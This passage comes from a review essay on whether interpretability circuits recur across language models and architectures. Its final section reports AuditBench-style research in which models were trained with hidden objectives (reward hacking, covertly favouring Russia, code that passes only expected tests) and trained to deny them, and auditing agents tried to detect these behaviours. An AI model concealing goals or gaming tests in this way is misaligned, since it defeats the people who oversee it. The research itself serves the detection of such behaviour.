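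### How much the heads explain

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt studied this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing induction heads with function vector heads. The average output of function vector heads on prompts for a task, such as naming a country's capital, works as a compact code for that task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of these heads attend to the example answers much as induction heads would, but don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

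Few heads in any model ranked in the top 2% as both induction heads and function vector heads, but a typical function vector head still had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the other heads in its model. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it much more. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

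On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. But a catalogue entry that described induction heads as the driver of in-context learning would mislead anyone who applied it to few-shot tasks in a large model. It would be safer to describe them as heads that copy repeated sequences.

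*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's ability to copy reveals little about what it will do with a prompt. The prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", the model must complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

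Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. Disabling the heads that most favoured copying made the copied answer less likely, but the models still preferred it. No set of five heads accounted for most of the effect. So copying, which induction heads seem best suited to explain, depends on many more parts of the model.

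### The same steps in a different architecture

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain the circuit in the form Olsson and colleagues described. Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for an equivalent. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the activations along a single path with those from a slightly different prompt, and measured how much the right answer's score fell.

In the plum example, replacing the state just before the second "plum" had the largest effect in layer 17 of 24. It had a smaller effect in layer 20 and almost none in most other layers. The pair "plum" and "seven" had entered the layer 17 state at "kite", one word later than in a transformer. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution, a filter that mixes each token with the few before it, and at "kite" this filter combined the two words and wrote them into the state. Wang and colleagues saw the same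 delay in an early look at another task. They could not explain it, since nothing obvious prevents the model from storing the pair at "seven".

Researchers who studied Mamba concluded that it uses the same algorithm as transformers, because both join neighbouring tokens, store the pair and look it up later. Their interventions are good evidence for what happens inside Mamba. However, they inferred the match with transformers by comparing two diagrams, and they acknowledge that they did not measure it.

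*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven architectures on the same task. Each small model read 32 pairs of symbols, each made up of a key and its value, followed by one of the keys again, and had to give that key's value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 C" the answer is 3. The team then replaced the key in its original pair with another symbol, which stopped the model from answering correctly. They restored the model's internal state at one position, between the first and second layers, to see where the missing information was.

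| State restored at | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| nothing restored | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| the partner (3) | 100% | 5.4% |
| the final key (C) | 4.3% | 90.3% |

The figures are the average probability of the right answer in the largest models. The transformer had stored the pair at the partner, as the induction circuit requires, but had not yet looked it up. Mamba had finished the look-up by the end of its first layer. Of the other five architectures, only Based worked like the transformer.

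Further interventions showed that Mamba's short convolution joined the two items in the pair, and Mamba could not learn the task without it. On a harder task with nested phrases, Mamba without the convolution instead used a two-layer method like the transformer's. Arora and colleagues eventually describe Mamba's normal method as induction too, carried out by different parts.

Whether transformers and Mamba share a circuit depends on how abstractly one describes the circuit. A catalogue entry could cover both by describing only the algorithm and leaving out attention heads, which Mamba lacks. Checking a model for the circuit would then require a test that doesn't rely on attention patterns.

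Even among transformers, the number of induction heads depends on how much copying the rest of the design already does. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with a built-in component that copies from the prompt. They copied better than ordinary models but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. This suggests that the circuit recurs in ordinary transformers probably because text contains many repetitions and nothing else in the design handles them.

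### Across seeds, sizes and training time

The previous-token head is the first half of the induction circuit. In the 36 Pythia models where Trott found heads with this attention pattern, larger models formed them slightly earlier, and their heads attended to the previous token more strongly. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are limited evidence that the heads develop alike, because curves that start near zero, rise once and level off tend to resemble each other. The shared starting point is more informative. The heads began to form at around 2 billion training tokens, which fits the timing that Olsson and colleagues found for induction heads in other models.

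Trott also describes earlier work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. The circuits developed on similar schedules in models of different sizes.

Individual heads can change function during training even when the schedule is stable. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the other direction. A list of heads made early in training could therefore be wrong by the end.

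In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked how often attention heads of any kind recur. They trained 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 random seeds for most and five for the largest. They used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention patterns on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match.

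In one eight-layer design, the average was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper designs generally, the middle layers were the least stable. This is discouraging for a catalogue, especially since in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

The high scores in early layers may not show that each head has its own counterpart in another run. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend to much the same tokens, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another run, so a high score shows only that the layer recurs. Two heads can also attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them.

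Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update, also made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable and barely changed accuracy. So two training runs with the same design and data could share more or fewer heads depending on the optimiser, even if the resulting models were equally good.

### Where model families differ

Induction heads also appear in current open-weight models, though to different extents. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured induction scores in models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Mistral had the highest average score and Qwen the lowest. Llama's average was about three-fifths of Mistral's.

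*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked all 208 attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B by a measure not designed to find induction. Four induction heads were in the top 15, including the model's strongest, which has an induction score of 0.94. The study could not check its explanation of the ranking against independent work because, as it notes, "No circuit catalog exists for Gemma".

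*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 study of how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, shows the clearest difference between model families. The researchers intervened on the models' internal activity to find the components responsible. Qwen models of different sizes had a very consistent circuit, in which a small set of attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of these models can do the task, so a new model's good performance is weak evidence that it has the Qwen circuit.

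Other comparisons find partial overlap. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52–82% similar in structure, and warns against calling them universal. Judging whether 52% is high would also require knowing how similar circuits for unrelated tasks are in the same models.

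*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) tried to separate the possible reasons for overlap. The study compared two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, in Python and Rust. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as a "for" loop, it found the neurons active across many varied examples. It then removed those also active when the keyword appeared outside its normal role, such as in a comment. The remaining share measured how much circuitry the model devotes to the construct itself.

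The results differed by question:

- The two models largely agreed on which constructs get the most dedicated circuitry. The rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, and Wilam attributes this agreement to the task.
- The programming language affected the amount. Rust constructs received two to three times as much as Python ones in both models.
- The location depended on the model. The signal peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language they were reading.
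- So did the way circuits grew from layer to layer. For some Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, and DeepSeek had almost none until layer 10.

This division of the question is useful, but the agreement on the first point doesn't establish that the models share a circuit. Two models can devote a similar share of neurons to loops and process loops differently. Both models also saw the same prompts, and a keyword that is easy to distinguish from its use in a comment could score highly in any network. Testing an untrained model would show how much of the correlation comes from the prompts. The differences in location also need checking, because the study counted a neuron as active above the same fixed level in both models, and typical activity may differ between models and layers. Wilam reports that ablations within the models confirmed that the circuits have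 a function, but a study of only two models can't identify which difference in their training or design matters.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) shows how a descriptive match can fail a causal test. It grouped tasks by how similar their circuits looked and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, such as one for numerical comparisons and another for subject–verb agreement. The researchers then tested nine heads in Pythia that seemed to serve tasks of every kind. The heads had no statistically significant effect on any task, and on the two where they appeared to help most, random sets of nine heads did as well or better. The researchers suggest that Pythia may do this work in later layers, or that their measurements were too noisy. Either is possible, but the shared heads have not yet been shown to do anything in Pythia.

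A more positive result concerns contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) identified 80 heads behind it in each of several models, then repeated the search with one type of relation between words at a time. In Mistral-7B, the separate searches together found 79 of the 80 heads, and each found about 41 of them on average. Picking 80 of the model's 1,024 heads at random would find about 6 (80 × 80 / 1,024). The same pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

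Comparing against randomly picked heads is a weak test here too, because some heads affect almost every output and would appear in any search. Each of the three models has a shared core, but nobody has matched the individual heads in one model's core to those in another's.

### One circuit, several tasks

A circuit could also be reusable within a single model. The best-known example involves indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In 2022 a team led by Kevin Wang traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name.

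In 2023 Merullo and colleagues compared this circuit with the one for another task, naming an object's colour. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the two circuits share some components, including induction heads. This suggests that a catalogue of components, such as a head that detects repetition, might be more useful than a catalogue of circuits for whole tasks.

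Later work has made the complete circuit look less reliable even for its own task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split several tasks, including this one, into variants, searched for a circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs. All three models tested had pairs of indirect object identification variants in which neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other.

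Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The study measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 62 connections at the lower median and 70 at the higher. "The indirect object identification circuit" may therefore be several circuits, and a catalogue entry would have to state which sentences it covers.

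### What has recurred, and in what sense

| What researchers compared | Sense of sameness | Models | Causal or descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning (Olsson and colleagues) | algorithm, causal role | 34 | causal in small models, correlational in large ones |
| Function vector heads and few-shot tasks (Yin and Steinhardt) | causal role | 12 | causal |
| Induction in Mamba and transformers (Wang and colleagues) | algorithm | one Mamba model, compared with the known transformer circuit | causal within Mamba, descriptive match |
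| Recall of paired symbols (Arora and colleagues) | algorithm, position of the stored pair | seven architectures, of which two used standard induction | causal |
| Previous-token heads (Trott) | attention pattern, timing | 36 | descriptive |
| Attention heads in general (Bali and colleagues) | attention pattern | 26 designs, 5 or 50 seeds each | descriptive match |
| Numerical comparison (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*) | wiring, position | several families, consistent only within Qwen | causal |
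| Circuitry for code constructs (Wilam) | features, by amount of circuitry | 2 | descriptive match, ablations within models |
| Heads shared by many tasks (*Beyond Patching*) | causal role | 2 | causal test failed in the second model |

Studies of larger numbers of models mostly compare timing or attention patterns. Interventions across many models have usually tested one type of head. They support the claim that heads which pass a given test have similar effects, which is narrower than the claim that the models share the same circuit.

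### Models are not independent samples

Most of these studies looked for something researchers already knew about. Suppose a language model contains 100 circuits and only five recur in other models. If researchers describe those five first, because they are the easiest to recognise, and then search new models only for them, every search will succeed even though the other 95 don't recur. The Gemma ranking partly avoids this problem because it didn't start from induction. The work on head stability also partly avoids it because it included every head, and it found many that did not recur well.

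A second problem is that the models may not be independent of one another. Biologists who compare species have to allow for common descent. Lions, tigers and leopards probably inherited their retractable claws from a common ancestor, so counting them as three cases would exaggerate the evidence that such claws evolve easily. Conant and Wagner made the same allowance for gene circuits by counting families of circuits instead of individual ones.

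The 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested include seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama. By Conant and Wagner's index, with model families in place of circuit families, that is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, quite close to the value for a single common ancestor. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If the results from any two models correlate at r, then n models carry about as much information as

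n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With r = 0.5, 34 models are worth about two. Nobody knows the right value of r for circuits, but it is unlikely to be zero for models that share a design and a body of text.

Unlike related species, the Pythia models didn't inherit their shared circuits, because each model started from its own random weights. A circuit found in all of them therefore formed separately in each. But the models were trained under the same conditions, so they can't show whether the circuit would form under different ones. An instruction-tuned model, by contrast, starts from the weights of its base model, so heads found in both were probably inherited.

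Trott adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. Even the comparison of Mamba with Pythia used models with the same tokenizer and training text. This choice sensibly isolated the effect of architecture, but it leaves open how much the shared text contributed.

Biologists are more confident that a trait is useful when it evolves separately in distant lineages. The induction circuit is the closest parallel, because versions of it form in architectures that share no attention heads, and because researchers can make it appear earlier or less often by changing the design. Researchers have tested few other circuits in a comparable way. Studying only one model family could mislead them, since in the study of numerical comparison, Qwen models used the same circuit at every size but other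 families compared numbers differently.

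## Testing whether a circuit explanation is unique and specific

Researchers have to describe a circuit correctly in one network before they can look for it in others. A catalogue assumes that each network has a single correct description for each behaviour. Recent studies give good reason to doubt this. Quite different descriptions of the same network can pass the standard tests, and a circuit that passes them may consist mostly of parts that the network uses for everything.

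### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation had to state where in the network the computation happens and which logic gates carry it out.

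They first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates. Suppose a unit's activation is a + b, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", the unit is an OR gate. If only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. Each reading had to be consistent with the readings of the units that feed into it, but the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

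Méloux and colleagues then started from the algorithm and searched for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these require different intermediate steps. The usual test of whether a network implements a given algorithm is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, overwrite the units that supposedly hold an intermediate value with their activations from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed this test every time, including some for each algorithm.

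These totals overstate the disagreement, because a circuit that works with or without a certain connection counts twice. But the two algorithms imply that the network computes different intermediate values, and the test could not determine which algorithm is correct.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Payne and Wagner found a similar effect in gene circuits. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to predict whether they would have more interpretations or fewer.

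Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The result is weak evidence about scale because those layers had only three units each.

Someone who studies one network can reasonably disregard uniqueness if an explanation predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Uniqueness matters more for a catalogue, because two explanations that fit one network equally well can make different predictions about the next. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest circuit, but simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

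### Matching any algorithm to any network

The interchange test is part of the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. The theory relies on an alignment between the network and the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as dividing the network's variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the leftover variables. The alignment also includes a rule for converting the activations in each algorithm variable's block into a value of that variable.

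A network may spread one value over many units, so researchers usually transform a layer's activations before dividing them into blocks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this transformation can be as complicated as one likes, provided it is reversible. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

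- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the test reveals nothing about how the network computes its answer.

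The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

In experiments, such maps could also be learned, even for networks that break the last assumption. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on the indirect object task, untrained Pythia models of every size passed the interchange test perfectly with a non-linear map. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% both before and throughout the model's training.

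### Which maps to allow

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. The proof doesn't cover linear maps, and their scores in Pythia-410M followed the model's performance much more closely. But this remedy assumes that networks encode features linearly, and several studies have found features that aren't encoded that way. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

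Testing the map on new kinds of input is more promising. The non-linear map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. In practice, even their flexible maps couldn't match every algorithm. On a task that compares pairs of vectors, one candidate algorithm copies the first vector and then computes the answer from the copy. This algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to their non-linear map being too small.

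Philosophers met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Some early philosophers held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the steps of the computation. Critics replied that such a mapping is too easy to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects that debate to neural networks and argues that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

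For each catalogue entry, researchers should probably decide in advance which kind of map is permitted, then fit the map on one set of inputs and test it on a clearly different set. They would also have to repeat the search in an untrained network.

### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit can pass an ablation test because the model needs those parts for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how often this happens in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

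For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit S consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits Cᵢ. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If the parts were chosen at random, almost none would appear in half of the examples, so reuse would be close to zero.

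To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and compared the damage to task A:

specificity gap = drop in A without A's circuit − average drop in A without another task's circuit

They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail. The coarse level treats attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as components, while the fine level uses the individual neurons inside those blocks.

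| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific. For example, removing the circuit for Boolean logic hurts addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. Neuron circuits are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

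The size of the components explains some of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are feed-forward blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has 23 components, and under EAP-IG more than nine-tenths of the components in the Gemma circuits were feed-forward blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, so two tasks could hardly have had very different circuits.

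Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For every task except addition, this reduced performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition's components were partly specific, since ablating them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

These results also affect how we should interpret earlier reports of shared circuits. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for the indirect object and coloured object tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. The two tasks may share an algorithm, or they may both need the same general-purpose parts. Comparing each circuit with the circuits for several unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

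### What level of detail to record

A catalogue of components would have stable entries, but many would list nearly the same parts. Entries in a catalogue of neurons would be distinctive but would cover only a small share of the activity on any one prompt. Still, a neuron circuit for one example contains at least 20,000 neurons, so even 4% of it is about a thousand. In four of the six tasks, removing the recurring neurons clearly lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. The exceptions were Boolean logic and the indirect object task.

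The finer level is also less suited to a catalogue because few neurons have a close counterpart in another model, even one that differs only in its random seed, as Gurnee and colleagues found. Researchers who know which neurons distinguish two tasks in one model therefore mostly can't find them in a second model by matching single neurons.

Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features, a possible intermediate level, in Gemma 2 2B. They found that feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They tested only one model and one family of autoencoders, so the result may not hold for others.

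The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 out of 1, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who compared an EAP-IG circuit from one model with a RelP circuit from another could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between the models.

As a workable compromise, the catalogue could describe general-purpose components once and require every task entry to report its specificity gap. Entries with a gap near zero would belong with the general-purpose components, however well they did on ablation tests.

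### When different circuits are one mechanism

Different circuits that pass the same tests may still describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such cases by changing the words in a task while keeping the task the same. The model reads five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then reads the first five again and has to predict the target, as an induction circuit would. The team built versions from rare words, common words and two groups in between, plus a control that sampled words by their frequency.

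The study used ACDC, a program that removes connections one at a time if removing them barely changes the output. Running it three times on each version, with new words each time, produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, which could suggest that models have special components for them.

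But repeated runs on words from the same frequency group also gave different circuits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, pairs of circuits for the same group had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different groups, a small but statistically reliable difference.

The team then tested what the extra connections do. They started with the core of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five versions, added the extra connections for one frequency group, and measured how much accuracy rose:

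transfer efficiency = average rise on the other versions / rise on the same version

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the same version and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. In every model except the smallest, the connections in at least three of the five circuits alone recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy.

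The results of interchange interventions were consistent with this. When the team replaced the model's internal state for one frequency group with its state for another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in models with 160 million or more parameters. The rate was no higher for swaps within a group.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. To test this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used separate parts for the two rules. In those six, transfer efficiency between rules averaged −0.056, and the overlap between the two rules' circuits was only 0.211. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they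 are this clearly separated.

The word-frequency result is convincing, but the study covers only one model family and a simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. It can't rule out differences between features inside a component. Transfer also depended on how the team ablated the remaining connections, and ranged from 66% to 96% when they used average activations. The earlier study that split tasks into variants found that different circuits for one task are not always interchangeable.

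Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ. The search may be noisy, several sub-networks may each be sufficient, or the model may contain independent routes to the same answer. Their evidence supports the first two. To demonstrate the third, which biologists call degeneracy, researchers would have to remove several circuits together.

Anyone building a catalogue should run the search at least three times and keep the connections that most runs agree on. An entry should also list connections and not just components, because a list of components can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. When the team kept every outgoing connection of the components in the core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by between 0.22 and 0.85.

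### Comparing explanations without writing them down

Researchers may be able to decide whether two models work alike without settling on one description. Sun and Toneva suggest treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test approximates this by altering parts of a model that don't affect the behaviour, and it distinguished the hand-written sorting and counting networks.

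In each of n rounds, the test makes two comparisons. The first scores 1 if model A's internal representations are at least as close to those of an altered copy of A as to those of model B, and 0 otherwise. The second does the same starting from B. If s is the total, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

When each model is as close to the other model as to its own copy, each comparison equals 1 about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. When each model is always closer to its own copy, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

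Sun and Toneva tried this on language models doing the indirect object task. Earlier research had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. They conclude that an explanation of Pythia-160M should also hold for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on this task. If so, researchers could save much work by studying the smaller model.

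They also compared GPT-2's ordinary text prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it did not differ from the average.

The method still requires finding the circuit, though not writing down the algorithm. Sun and Toneva relied on previously published indirect object circuits to alter the parts that don't matter. If several circuits are equally valid, choosing another could give different copies and perhaps a different score.

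Another weakness of the comparison between families is that the Pythia models share a design and training data, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. The hand-built networks partly address this, because networks with different designs but the same algorithm still matched. A stronger test would use pretrained models from one family that solve a task in different ways.

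Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that relate representations to explanations. In simplified form, the upper bound is

distance between explanations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + error terms

where κ measures how much the networks that fit one explanation can differ from one another. A vague explanation fits many different networks, so its κ is large and the bound guarantees little even if the two models have identical representations. If researchers allow every possible map, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, κ is as large as it can be. Another bound runs the other way: sufficiently different representations imply different explanations. Both bounds assume, among other things, that a linear map can roughly convert each layer's representation into the model's output and back.

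### What biologists had to measure and interpretability researchers have to choose

Biologists also found that wiring alone does not determine function, but part of their problem was missing information. In Payne and Wagner's enumeration, most of the ambiguity disappeared once the gates, which biologists can measure, were known. Neural network researchers have no comparable gap, because they know every weight and can change any activation. As Geiger and colleagues point out, only computing power limits what they can observe or test. Makou and colleagues could extract 75 circuits and train new models with known mechanisms as a check, which would be very hard to do with living cells.

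But Méloux and colleagues also knew every weight in their XOR network and still found thousands of explanations. More measurements wouldn't have helped, because the ambiguity came from how they described the network.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this happens. A small circuit receives two pairs of bits and checks whether both pairs match or both fail to match. One description has two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and the answer depends on both. Another description keeps the first variable but replaces the second with one that already holds the answer. Either set of variables can be calculated from the other, so both descriptions contain the same information. However, an intervention that changes only "the first pair matches" changes the answer in the first description but not in the second.

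The choice of units also affected the dispute over the clock and the pizza, where networks looked similar or different depending on what researchers measured. A catalogue could settle such choices by convention, for instance by allowing only linear maps. That would rule out the translation between the two descriptions above and make entries easier to compare. But if a network encoded one of the variables non-linearly, the catalogue would miss a circuit that the network has.

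## What a circuit catalogue would change in auditing AI models

An alignment audit searches for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model, such as a tendency to mislead users. Auditors do much of this by talking to the model, but those with access to its weights can also examine its activations. A catalogue of circuits would save them effort only if findings about one model help with the next. Existing audits give some evidence on this, mostly about features and directions rather than whole circuits.

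### Looking for planted behaviours

A good way to test an auditing method is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work, and the researchers had also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

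People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. All 56 were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each taught one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The team then trained every version not to admit the behaviour, using either a mild method or a stricter one that also penalised earlier confessions.

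The agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It ended by making ten guesses and succeeded if any of them captured the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone, and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with the three best tools. All three use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none uses the internals of the model under investigation.

Five other tools read or changed the model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder. Two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as an early guess at the next token, and an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the model:

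| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with the five internal tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| documents | mild | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| conversations | mild | about 34% either way |
| documents | strict | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| conversations | strict | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The gains therefore did not transfer even under favourable conditions. All 56 models are the same Llama with small additions to its weights, so their activation spaces should be very similar. The autoencoder was a public one that the company Goodfire had made for Llama 3.3 70B. A mismatch between coordinate systems probably explains little of the failure. The gains may have failed to transfer partly because the team refined its tools on 12 of the models, none of which had the stricter training.

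The agent also struggled to use good evidence. In some models that had learned to write code that passes only the expected tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, which it identified in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in only 1 with chat alone. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

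Coming up with the right hypothesis seems to be the hard part, and a catalogue could help with that. If an entry linked those format features to a known way of cheating on tests, the auditor would know what to try next. But auditors can also use tools that need no access to the model's internals and currently work better.

### What developers redo for each new model

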